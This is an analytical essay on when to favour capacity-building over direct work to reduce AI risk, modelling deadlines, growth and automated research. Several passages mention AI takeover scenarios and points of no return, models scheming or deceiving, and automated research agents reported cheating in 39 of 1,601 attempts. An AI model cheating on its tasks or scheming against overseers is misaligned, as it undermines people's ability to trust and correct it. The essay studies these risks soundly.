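# How the time left before a critical period changes which risk-reduction work is worth most

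## What is being compared, and what counts as the deadline?

Some work to reduce a large-scale danger helps at once, and some helps only after years, so which is worth more depends partly on how much time remains before the danger arrives. Suppose a funder worried about advanced AI can afford one of two grants. One would pay for a training programme that produces working researchers in five years. The other would pay for a technical project that finishes this year, such as a better way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its users. If the danger comes in three years, the training grant will have achieved almost nothing, because the students will still be in training. If it comes in thirty, the graduates may have worked on the problem for 25 years, while the technical project may have fixed a fault in a kind of system that nobody uses any more.

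The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people who are decades away from a threat should favour finding the right direction, improving their own abilities and recruiting others, and should leave most research on specific risks for later. Owen Cotton-Barratt added in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that uncertainty about when threats will come is a reason to do some direct work now, since only today's workers can do anything about a threat that comes soon.

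Both were writing about existential risk. Ord's book *The Precipice*, as quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, defines this as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition includes extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. An earlier definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reproduced in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, but it also centres on permanence. A planner who fails to prevent an existential catastrophe cannot learn from the failure and try again, so help that comes too late is worth little.

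The funder should compare marginal value, meaning how much one more unit of effort (a researcher-year, say, or a million dollars) lowers the risk, given what everyone else is already doing. A field can be very valuable as a whole even though one more researcher-year adds hardly anything.

The critical period is the stretch of time in which events decide the risk, and after which most preparation no longer helps. The deadline is the date that period starts, and the remaining time runs from now until the deadline. An intervention's lead time is the time between starting it and its having an effect. Subtracting the lead time from the deadline gives the last useful starting date. For example, if the deadline is the end of 2035, a programme with a five-year lead time has to start by the end of 2030.

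Early-stage interventions build capacity for later use, for example by training people, founding a field, raising funds or setting priorities. Late-stage interventions, or direct work, act directly on the risk, for example by solving a specific technical problem or getting a specific rule passed. Early-stage work is usually slow and direct work is usually quick, but there are exceptions. A review of priorities is early-stage work, but it can take a month and redirect a budget the month after. Foundational research concerns the risk itself, but Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) lists it with doctorates and new organisations among the things that pay off only after a number of years.

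A single research project can also build capacity. Ord acknowledged in 2014 that some technical research should come early because it can show whether a risk is credible or make the subject respectable enough to attract academics. He counted these benefits as capacity-building. A reader who replied to the Global Priorities Project version of his essay argued that a movement needs something to form around, and that interesting research attracts researchers, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk. The funder's one-year project may therefore also recruit a few researchers, and a fair comparison has to count that benefit along with the research itself.

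### Three readings of the claim

The usual claim is that direct work loses value as the deadline gets later. This claim has three readings that are easy to confuse. The invented figures below show how they differ, using arbitrary units of risk reduction.

| | Deadline in 3 years | Deadline in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Training programme, begun today | 0 | 30 |
| Technical project, carried out today | 8 | 1 |
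| Same project, carried out in the last year before the deadline | 10 | 10 |

On the relative reading, direct work loses ground to early-stage work when the deadline is further away. The technical project beats the training programme when three years remain and loses to it by thirty to one when twenty remain. This doesn't require the project itself to become less valuable. If it were worth 8 under either deadline, the programme would still overtake it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives possible real examples of both kinds of work. Outreach to school and university students looks much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045, while detailed plans that rely on existing techniques look most valuable if it happens soon. These are judgements by people in the field, not measurements, but the lead times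 make them hard to dispute.

On the absolute reading, a unit of direct work done today loses value whatever the alternatives are, so the 8 becomes a 1. Ord makes this claim too. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research later. It might address the wrong risk, or the right risk in the wrong way. Other people might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. He also guessed that labour spent now on growth or on better direction could produce ten times as much value. If the two guesses share a baseline, they imply that a good use of an hour is worth a hundred times as much as a bad one, which is a very large difference to infer from two guesses.

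The difference between the relative and absolute readings matters to a funder who has no training programme to support. If only the relative reading holds, direct work is no less valuable now than it would be later, and the funder should pay for a direct project today. If the absolute reading also holds, it may be better to keep the money and pay for a similar project nearer the deadline.

The remaining reading, that direct work loses value whenever anyone does it, is false. Ord's reasons depend on how much time separates the work from the threat (the main one, which he calls nearsightedness, is that we know less about what will help with a distant threat), and that time shrinks as the years pass. If the deadline is twenty years away, a project in the nineteenth year is as close to the threat as a project today would be if the deadline were next year. Somebody still has to solve the technical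 problem eventually, and the programme's graduates are worth 30 in the table only because they will go on to do direct work.

To write the readings in symbols, let *D*(*t*, *T*) be the value of a unit of direct work at time *t* when the deadline is *T*, and let *E*(*t*, *T*) be the same for early-stage work, with today as time 0. The relative reading is that *E*(0, *T*) / *D*(0, *T*) rises with *T*. The absolute reading is that *D*(0, *T*) falls as *T* rises. The false reading is that *D*(*t*, *T*) falls as *T* rises for every *t* up to the deadline.

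The false reading contains a little truth. Cotton-Barratt points out that a later deadline gives other people more time to work on the problem, and perhaps more reason to notice it. If returns diminish, each unit of work then adds less, even in the final year. He assumes that a unit's chance of solving the problem is inversely proportional to the total work the problem will receive. On that assumption, tripling the total work would cut the 10 in the bottom right of the table to about 3. This reduction comes from other people's extra work, so it wouldn't apply to a risk that stayed neglected until a distant deadline.

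### Threats with a date and threats without one

The idea of a deadline fits some threats better than others. If astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course, they can calculate the date of impact, but undiscovered asteroids pose a roughly steady chance of disaster every year. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, calls this a state risk, a term it traces to Bostrom. A state risk comes from remaining in a certain condition, and it adds up over time. A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent becomes 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent, over a century.

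If the yearly risk is constant, there is no deadline. Each unprotected year adds the same risk, which is a reason to act soon. But a longer period of exposure favours capacity-building, much as a more distant deadline would. Suppose that direct work would halve the yearly risk from today, and that capacity-building would cut it by four-fifths but only after five years. Over ten years of exposure, direct work removes about five years' worth of risk and capacity-building removes four. Over thirty years, direct work removes fifteen and capacity-building twenty.

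Climate change builds up over time, and EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* contrasts it with asteroids because its effects are likely to be moderate in the near term but may be large in the long term. Large effects within a decade would more likely come from unforeseen feedbacks than from accumulated industrial emissions, so the right work depends on the period a planner has in view. Because the harm comes well after its cause, the chance to prevent the damage can also pass before the damage shows. For such cases, Ord advises focusing on "the time of action", when people can still do something, more than on when the event itself happens. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes this advice with approval in *The date of AI Takeover*.

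The EA Forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, where the danger comes from moving to a new state and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. AI would then have a critical period, as the known asteroid does, but nobody could calculate its date. But if *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* is right to separate decisive AI catastrophes from accumulative ones, the accumulative kind would be more like climate change, and no single date would mark the end of useful preparation for it.

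### Where the deadline falls for AI

Ord sets the deadline by what AI can do to the world. In his Forethought essay, it is the point at which AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He calls AI at this level transformative. He chose this point because people mostly want their plans to pay off before then, and plans that mature afterwards are likely to suffer serious disruption. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he described the takeover threshold as "the deadline for alignment" and said that people mainly use such forecasts to learn when they must have had their impact by.

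Ord deliberately keeps this threshold loose. AI might double the pace of research some years before or after it could seize power. His list joins the conditions with "or", but his own forecast, with a median of 2038, is for AI that meets both the takeover condition and the progress condition. The deadline could fall in quite different years depending on which wording is used.

Ord defends the vagueness with a story about hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud. From the valley, they can see that they should pack ropes for the stretch with poor visibility, but once they are climbing through a thickening haze, no single step takes them into the cloud. The concept is most useful at a distance and least useful at the edge, and by late 2026 people were arguing about the edge. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, judged that the world was already in the early stages of the singularity, the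 runaway phase of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of forecasters who had just revised their dates, included a section headed "Time Until What?" Nikola Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, urged most non-technical people in AI safety to switch to work that could pay off within six to twelve months. A five-year training programme is close to worthless on Jurkovic's view, but on Ord's median it would finish about seven years before the deadline.

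Even a precisely defined threshold could be the wrong date to plan around. Kokotajlo argues for using the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much, which may come years before any visible takeover. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. In another, weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. He adds that people working to reduce the risk might lose their influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

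The latest useful date to start also depends on the type of work. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord imagines a town beside a volcano, where experts disagree about whether an eruption is one year away or ten. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, but long enough to prepare an evacuation. Ten years is enough for both. The earthworks therefore have an earlier deadline than the evacuation plan, even though both prepare for the same eruption.

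Levin, writing in the newsletter Multiplier, would move the deadline in the opposite direction from Kokotajlo, replacing it with a spread of important decisions, some already made and many still to come after AI passes the famous milestones. The essay draws on estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which give about an even chance that AI research is fully automated by March 2031 but place some 40 per cent of the decisions' importance after 2036. If that is right, work that matures after full automation keeps a good part of its value.

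These differences in definition can change which option is better. Levin's example is a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028 and makes its holder 40 per cent more effective from then until the end of 2036. If the deadline is the end of 2033, someone who starts work at once gets seven years of impact, and someone who takes the degree first gets five years at 1.4 times the rate, which is also seven. If the deadline is a year earlier, starting at once is better, by 6 to 5.6, and if it is a year later, the degree is better, by 8.4 to 8.

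## Why should more time favour early-stage work?

The master's degree in Levin's example is the better choice when the deadline is late because it takes two years regardless, while its benefit accumulates every year until the deadline. Much early-stage work is similar, but accumulation is only one reason to do such work first. Ord's 2014 paper described five effects. Nearsightedness is a reason to postpone direct work, while course setting, self-improvement and growth are reasons to build capacity early. Serial depth is also a reason to start early, but on direct work, so it doesn't fit the usual claim well.

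### Why direct work can wait

Ord illustrates nearsightedness with someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that regulation would have achieved more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway. She made no mistake given what she knew, but if she had spent those ten years later, they would have been more likely to go to the most useful work.

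Together, a few modest doubts of this kind can greatly reduce the value of early work. Suppose that a project today has a 55 per cent chance of addressing the right risk, the same chance of taking the right approach, and the same chance of not duplicating what others would do, and that later tools would let a researcher finish it in 55 per cent of the time. Then it is worth 0.55^4, or about 9 per cent, of a well-aimed project done with the later tools. The figures are invented, and some of the same doubts will apply to work done near the deadline, but someone could reach Ord's guess of less than a tenth this way without thinking any single mistake very likely.

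Waiting helps only if people learn more about the threat in the meantime, either by studying it or by building the thing that will pose it. In the case of AI, companies do the building whether or not safety researchers are at work. Ord points out in his Forethought essay that large language models and the transformer design behind them did not exist nine years before 2026, so a researcher in 2014 who wanted to fix the faults of a particular kind of advanced AI would have had to guess what kind it would be.

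### Why capacity should come early

Course setting means finding out that effort is going in the wrong direction and redirecting it. If a correction makes a community's work better by *g* each year, and *T* years remain, it is worth about *gT*, so the same correction is worth ten times as much with twenty years left as with two. In Ord's example, effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) are training specialists for one risk when they should be training generalists. He counted his own paper as course setting.

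Self-improvement is also worth more when more time is left. A degree, better time management or political influence lets a person do more in every later year. An organisation might become more efficient or less likely to collapse. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep, which excludes much real capacity.

Growth can do better than this, because an hour of work now can produce many hours later. The simplest route is to earn money and invest it. At a real return of 3 per cent a year, savings buy twice as much labour after about 23 years. Recruitment can be faster, since recruits recruit others. Ord thought a movement could grow by more than 10 per cent a year for a while, and that an early hour of movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. At 20 per cent a year, compounding alone takes about 25 years to give a hundredfold return, and at 14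 per cent it takes about 35, so Ord's estimate suits a distant deadline. Growth of 20 per cent a year multiplies the original hour about ninefold over twelve years, but less than twofold over three.

Ord made his guesses about size (a tenth for specific research, tenfold for growth or better direction) when he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. A survey of 174 experts had given a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them had said 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038. That is close to the survey's 2040, though for a different threshold, but twelve years have passed, so the remaining time has roughly halved. He also wanted more work on direction, self-improvement and growth over "the next decade", and more research on specific risks in the decades after it. That decade ended in 2024, so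 on his schedule the balance should already have moved some way towards direct work.

Nobody has measured whether the advice was right. In 2026, an EA Forum editor featured the Global Priorities Project version of the paper again and asked readers whether more of the past decade's effort should have gone to funding, influence and community growth. One person replied that talent and money had several times been drawn away from good sources of growth, but was wary of second-guessing "a pretty marked success".

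### The odd case of serial depth

Some research may have to be done in sequence, just as a skyscraper's ninth storey has to be built before its tenth. If a solution takes six such steps of a year each, someone has to begin at least six years before the deadline, and hiring ten times as many people in the last year won't make up for a late start.

If the chain of steps will take about all the time left, direct work has to start today, which is the opposite of the usual advice. With twenty years left, a six-year chain can wait fourteen years, which the planner can spend building capacity. Ord was less certain about the effect of serial depth than about the other effects. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compares with the danger of starting on the wrong problem.

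### Why flexible resources suffer less

Nearsightedness would also undermine capacity-building if the capacity suited only one threat, since experts on the wrong risk are no more useful than papers on it. Ord therefore favours general-purpose resources, such as money, advocates and political influence, which people can apply to whatever the last steps turn out to be.

Suppose that two risks are equally likely to become urgent. A specialist in one of them will be worth 10 if that risk becomes urgent and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of 5. Money is less specialised and may be worth only 7, but it is worth 7 whichever risk becomes urgent. It is therefore better to accumulate money until the planner is more than 70 per cent sure which risk it will be, and planners usually become that sure late.

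Influence is easier to redirect from one cause to another than to save for later. A good relationship with today's officials can help with any of several risks, but only while those officials are in office. Ord points out in a Forethought essay that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, it will come two US presidential terms after the current one, and different companies may be in the lead.

### Where the rule weakens or reverses

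Ord allowed that some direct research should come early because it brings a field credibility or recruits. But if all early research that proves worthwhile counts as growth, no evidence could show that the rule was wrong. A funder can keep the rule testable by asking what a project would be worth if its results were useless for the final problem. A demonstration that convinces computer scientists to take a risk seriously would still be worth a lot, while a fix for one model's fault that the next model won't have would be worth almost nothing. Ord's own book, *The Precipice*, is an example of the first kind. According to his Forethought essay, he hesitated to write it because he thought advanced AI might be too close, and people working on the biggest risks now tell him that it inspired them.

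Growth also levels off. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of people in a movement at time *t*. A recruiting drive that brings the growth curve forward by a short time δ adds roughly δ × (*N*(*T*) − *N*(0)) person-years of work by the deadline *T*. While membership is compounding, the value of the drive compounds too, but once everyone likely to join has joined, *N*(*T*) stops rising and a later deadline adds nothing more. If a movement grows from 1,000 people to a ceiling of 10,000, a one-month head start adds about 750 person-years, whether the deadline comes just after the movement reaches the ceiling or fifty years later. By contrast, work that raises the ceiling provides extra person-years every year, which is why Ord would treat a change that lifts an organisation's fundraising from $10,000 a year to a lasting $1 million as self-improvement.

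Ord helped to launch Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, in 2009. His Forethought essay presents its more than 10,000 members as an example of compounding. But in its evaluation of 2023–2024, Giving What We Can reported that yearly pledge growth was about 40 per cent lower than in 2020–2022, while yearly costs were about 2.5 times higher. It attributed part of the extra cost to the one-off expense of becoming independent and part to diminishing returns on spending for growth. It attributed some of the slowdown to the wider effective altruism movement.

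AI safety seems to be at a stage of faster growth. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or about 40 per cent a year. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, thinks the 2025 figure misses people in companies and universities.

Capacity also decays as people lose interest, change their values or take other jobs. Savoie (2018), in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, found that roughly half of a small group of acquaintances in effective altruism had drifted away over five years. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, reviewed more samples and concluded that drop-out among highly engaged people was lower than earlier estimates. A reader who pooled the surveys with known sample sizes calculated a drop-out rate of about 23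 per cent over five years, with a range from 5 to 41 per cent.

The difference between these drop-out rates matters a great deal when the deadline is distant. If half of those remaining leave every five years, a recruit works for about seven years on average, even if the deadline is a century away. If 23 per cent leave every five years, the average is nineteen years. When people leave fast enough, a later deadline is a reason to recruit later, unless each recruit brings in a replacement before leaving. Drop-out probably slows once the less committed have gone, so these averages are likely to be too low for the people who stay longest.

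In his Forethought essay, Ord worries that if many years pass without transformative AI, people will regard those who warned about it as discredited. He expects some of this in 2027, because many journalists reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, though its writers meant it as an illustration. A campaign that wins attention by naming an early date may therefore have less influence if transformative AI arrives later.

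Money can be saved for the critical period, but its owners may be unable to spend it quickly then. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and vet things to fund. Hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, granting $10 billion would take between 100 and 330 grantmaker-years, and according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* there are only a few dozen such grantmakers in the world.

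One reader disputed the diagnosis and named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million, adding that a rival fund gives away millions after a month or two of part-time investigation. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave general reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want other donors, its extra spending may fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or it may be waiting for staff to review it. He added that most of his team's new staff time would probably go into strategy and finding founders for projects that didn't exist yet. Part of the shortage therefore comes from funders' standards, which a funder in a hurry could lower. Still, experienced founders and grantmakers take time to develop, so a planner who saves only money may end up short of them.

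Ord's researcher wastes her decade if others would have done the same research, but others joining the field later can also be a reason to act now. Ord's Forethought essay argues that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later, and that this raises the value of direct work now. If all that matters is the total work done by the deadline, though, an hour today has the same marginal value as an hour later. An hour today is worth more only if someone uses the work before the field grows, perhaps because the danger comes early (the case Cotton-Barratt stressed in reply to Ord), or if it changes what later researchers work on. Growth in the field also makes training less valuable, since one more graduate matters less in a field of 50,000 people than in one of 1,000.

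### When AI systems can do the research

Ord listed better tools among the reasons to wait. An AI system that does the research itself is an extreme example, and such systems already exist for some alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each agent read the literature, proposed a way of retraining a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, checked its scores on several tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For seven of the faults, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to devise a method. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap to a perfect score than the best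 human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, and each human researcher cost $150 an hour. A team of five agents cost about $20 an hour, less than a seventh of the cost of one person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But someone who waits would have that same advantage, because they could make 150 attempts cheaply.

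In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. If that is true of research more widely, a programme that spends years teaching people to choose research directions is preparing them for a job that AI can also do. This is a reason to doubt that funders should train people instead of paying for direct work that AI will soon do.

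Human researchers effectively face an earlier deadline if AI will automate their work. The training programme in the first table was worth 30 with a deadline in twenty years, because after five years of training the graduates would have fifteen years to work. If AI takes over their kind of research in year eight, they have only three years, and the programme is worth 6. If AI takes over in year four, before they graduate, the programme is worth nothing, even though the danger is still sixteen years away. So a long remaining time does not guarantee that training beats direct work.

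Experts disagree about how soon this might happen. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. If they are right, students who start a five-year programme now will graduate too late for most research jobs. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord said that AI systems improving themselves probably won't set off an explosion in capabilities and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

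In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They expected that, with automation, they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years, but more people who can judge what to study and whether a result is sound. Such people are already scarce, and each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers. Training many of them therefore requires training some mentors first, and these stages have to happen in order. These were impressions from interviews, and nobody had systematically checked how well the organisation's similar 2024 report had held up.

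#### What can people leave to later AI?

Some people in the field say that "most of the relevant AI-safety work will be done at crunch time" and that work done now is marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* accepts that this view has some logic but suggests that it may reflect a shortage of ideas. The two models in the title, at least in their simplest form, give different answers about how much early work matters. Suppose that people do 1,000 units of work now and AI systems do 100,000 later. If the two add together, doubling the human work raises the total by about 1 per cent. If the human work multiplies the usefulness of the AI work, doubling it doubles the result. A fix for one known fault is probably additive, while a reliable way to tell good AI-written research from bad would be multiplicative.

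Forethought's *Which questions can't we punt?* applies similar reasoning to AI strategy, the study of what people should do about advanced AI. It guesses that capacity for this research will grow a hundredfold in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. It recommends postponing most questions that don't need answers before then, such as how to divide up galaxies and how to design laws for living alongside superintelligent agents. Most of the questions it would work on now concern the next few years, such as which checks on power will stop working as AI spreads. It also includes some abstract questions, because AI may become good at research within existing concepts before it can devise new ones, and because some answers may require a lot of work that can't be done in parallel. Even for questions it would postpone, the essay recommends a brief first look in case the forecast is wrong.

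A reader replied that the prospect of AI help reduces the value of present work, but often by too little to settle the choice. If there is an even chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, human work on it now keeps about half its value. A question that was more than twice as good as the alternative would still be the better choice. At a 90 per cent chance, the value falls to about a tenth, but the reader thought it hard to be more confident than that. Outsiders might not get access to the best systems, people might need the answer early, or AI might become good at engineering well before philosophy. Someone on Forethought's side responded that more than 90 per cent is reasonable for tasks that will become very easy. By analogy, people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to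 think about space before anyone reached the moon.

For alignment, it is less clear that later AI will produce work that people can trust. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much of the field consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An AI trained to win human approval on such tasks will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice. This could happen even if the AI were not trying to deceive anyone.

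They also worry about how people combine results. Ten AI-written papers might each give evidence that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). If each paper halves the odds of scheming and the papers are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But if all ten rest on one assumption with a one-in-ten chance of being false, and would have come out the same way if it were false, the odds fall only to about a tenth of what they were. The ten papers would look the same to a reader in both cases. Researchers in other sciences recover from errors like this by trying again, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

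Bowkis and colleagues therefore want progress now on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people check work they couldn't judge unaided, and on predicting whether skills an AI learns on easy tasks carry over to hard ones. The results with automated researchers are consistent with this, because Chen and colleagues chose faults for which people had already built tests, and say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Where a fault has no test, someone still has to discover it before the agents have anything to optimise.

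Other jobs will remain slow however much AI labour there is. Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, gives the examples of changing a company's culture and improving hardware and physical security, which can each take months or years. A safety method that needs a large share of a company's computing power also needs its leaders' support, which more research won't supply. Serial depth, the effect that Ord trusted least, becomes more important when labour is plentiful, because work that can be split among many workers is finished quickly and the steps that have to happen in order determine how long a project takes.

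Hobbhahn also suggests that researchers prepare for automated researchers by writing well-defined project proposals and building measures of progress that are hard to game. He expects more capable systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but still thinks it worthwhile because a head start of a few months could let each generation of AI help make the next one safer. He asks which safety method could turn a billion dollars' worth of computing into a predictable increase in safety. Without a good answer, money saved for the final period may be as hard to spend on automated researchers as on human ones.

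All plans to leave work to later AI depend on the order in which AI's abilities arrive. Wehner, in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, sketches two futures. In one, AI greatly speeds up capabilities work, but alignment depends on new concepts and doesn't speed up much until 2032, by which time it is far behind. In the other, AI helps to solve key alignment problems in 2030, two years before it can do much to accelerate capabilities. Postponing alignment research works well in the second future and badly in the first. Developers could improve the odds by slowing down. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers this extremely important, because even AI that is capable of alignment research will be of little use if nobody gives it the time, money and computing power to do the research.

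## With a known deadline, when should effort switch to direct work?

Capacity is worthless if nobody uses it before the deadline, so even a planner who accepts all of Ord's reasons for building capacity first must stop building at some point. A planner who knows the deadline can use a simple model to work out when.

Suppose a group starts with one unit of capacity, which could be one person or a team of twenty. When it puts its capacity into direct work, each unit of capacity yields one unit of work a year. When it reinvests, by recruiting, training or raising funds, its capacity grows at a rate *g*. It can also divide its effort between the two. The group wants as much direct work as possible by the deadline *T* and doesn't mind in which year the work happens. If *k* is capacity and *u* is the share of effort that goes to direct work, then

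d*k*/d*t* = *g*(1 − *u*)*k*, and total work = ∫ *uk* d*t* from 0 to *T*.

One unit of effort at time *t* produces one unit of work if used for direct work. If reinvested, it produces *g* units of extra capacity, which can do *g* × (*T* − *t*) units of work by the deadline. Reinvestment is better as long as more than 1/*g* years remain. Well before that point, its advantage is even larger because the group can reinvest the extra capacity too. So the group should reinvest everything until *T* − 1/*g* and then do only direct work. By the switching date, its capacity has grown to e^(*gT* − 1), and it works for the remaining 1/*g* years, so it does e^(*gT* − 1)/*g* units of direct work in total.

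If *g* = 0.25, which is about 28 per cent a year with compounding, the direct phase is the last four years, whatever the deadline.

| Deadline | Best plan | Total direct work | Total with direct work from the start | Value today of reinvesting, relative to direct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Direct work throughout | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 years | Direct work throughout | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 years | Reinvest for 6 years, then direct work | 17.9 | 10 | 4.5 |
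| 20 years | Reinvest for 16 years, then direct work | 218 | 20 | 55 |

The last column, the ratio *E*(0, *T*)/*D*(0, *T*), rises as the deadline gets later, as the relative reading of the usual claim requires. The absolute reading doesn't apply here, because a unit of direct work done today counts as 1 under every deadline. Compounding is enough to make the relative claim true, even without nearsightedness.

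Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive a general rule that covers this case as well as problems from biology, economics and machine learning. The rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two are equal. In this model, waiting increases capacity by 25 per cent a year but uses up part of the time left for direct work. That time shrinks at 5 per cent a year with twenty years left, 10 per cent with ten left, and 25 per cent with four left. A fixed deadline therefore acts like a discount rate that rises as the deadline approaches.

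A group loses little by switching at slightly the wrong time, but it loses more by switching late than by switching early. Switching two years too early loses 9 per cent of the possible total, and switching two years too late loses 18 per cent. At four years, the losses are 26 and 100 per cent. This difference between early and late matters more to planners who don't know the deadline.

### Where the large numbers come from

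The figure of 218 depends heavily on the growth rate. If *g* is 0.10, the direct phase lasts ten years, so reinvesting gains nothing with a ten-year deadline. With a twenty-year deadline, the total is 27 units of work. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year and thinks a similar pace could continue for another ten or twenty years. Over twenty years, the total would be about 26 at 10 per cent growth and about 143 at 25 per cent, compared with 20 from direct work alone.

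For AI safety, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical staff since 2010 and found growth of 21 per cent a year, which would give about 87. The count assumes that each organisation has always had its current number of staff, so it probably overstates the early numbers and understates growth. In the non-technical part of the field, a straight line fits the data well, which is a warning that this part may be adding the same number of people every year and not compounding.

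It is also unclear how much of this growth the field caused, since some newcomers probably came because AI was in the news. The *g* in the model should include only growth that the group's effort causes, because people who would have come anyway are no reason to reinvest. Most of the field's members were doing research or policy work at the time, so the headcounts also don't show how fast the field would have grown if everyone had recruited.

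If people also leave at a rate *d*, new recruits have less time to make up for the effort put into them, and the direct phase lengthens to −ln(1 − *d*/*g*)/*d* years. The value-drift surveys give two drop-out rates, 23 per cent and 50 per cent over five years. With *g* at 0.25 before drop-out and a twenty-year deadline, the lower rate cuts total direct work from 218 to 86, and the higher rate cuts it to 19. Direct work from the start would yield 12 and 7 respectively, so reinvesting is still better. If people leave as fast as a fully committed group can recruit them, reinvesting is no longer better under any deadline. A yearly chance that the whole movement collapses reduces the expected total in the same way. Forethought suggests allowing for such dangers in the growth rate, which is reasonable, but growth measured from headcounts already accounts for ordinary departures, so subtracting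 them again would count them twice.

A ceiling on growth changes the results most when the deadline is distant. Without a ceiling, sixteen years of reinvestment would turn a field of 1,100 people into one of 60,000. With a forty-year deadline, the field would have nearly nine million people by the switching date. The results change if growth follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, slowing as the group approaches ten times its starting size. With twenty years left, the group should then switch after about ten years rather than sixteen, and it does 58 units of work. With forty years left, it should switch after about fifteen years, and it does 206 units, compared with 32,000 in the model without a ceiling. The direct phase takes up most of any long wait, rather than a fixed four years, because recruiting adds little once the group is nearly full.

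The problem itself may limit how large a community is useful. In a later note on *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt wrote that some problems may need only a small community, while global poverty benefits from more supporters even when it already has many. A commenter on the AI safety headcounts thought that a few thousand focused people could make progress on a major technical problem, citing the Human Genome Project among other examples. Someone else replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

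The shortage of mentors that MATS Research reported also lowers *g*. In the model, recruits are useful immediately, but training takes time. If recruits need *L* years before they can work or train anyone else, the last worthwhile moment to reinvest is *T* − 1/*g* − *L*. With a five-year programme and *g* = 0.25, that is nine years before the deadline, and the delay also cuts the growth rate during the building phase from 0.25 to about 0.13.

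Some people may have to switch even earlier if the direct work includes steps that must be done in order. The model doesn't account for this, because it treats four years of work by 55 people as equal to twenty years by eleven. A series of six one-year steps wouldn't fit into a four-year direct phase, so some members would have to start it while the others kept recruiting.

Risk reduction may rise much more slowly than total work. If each doubling of total work lowers the risk by the same amount, going from 20 units to 218 is about eleven times as much work but only about three and a half doublings. The best switching date stays the same, since the plan with the most work still gives the most benefit. The best date does change if returns diminish within each year, perhaps because AI companies can adopt only so many safety methods at once. Tannira and Bettencourt show that a payoff proportional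 to effort leads to an abrupt switch, while diminishing returns favour spreading the effort over time.

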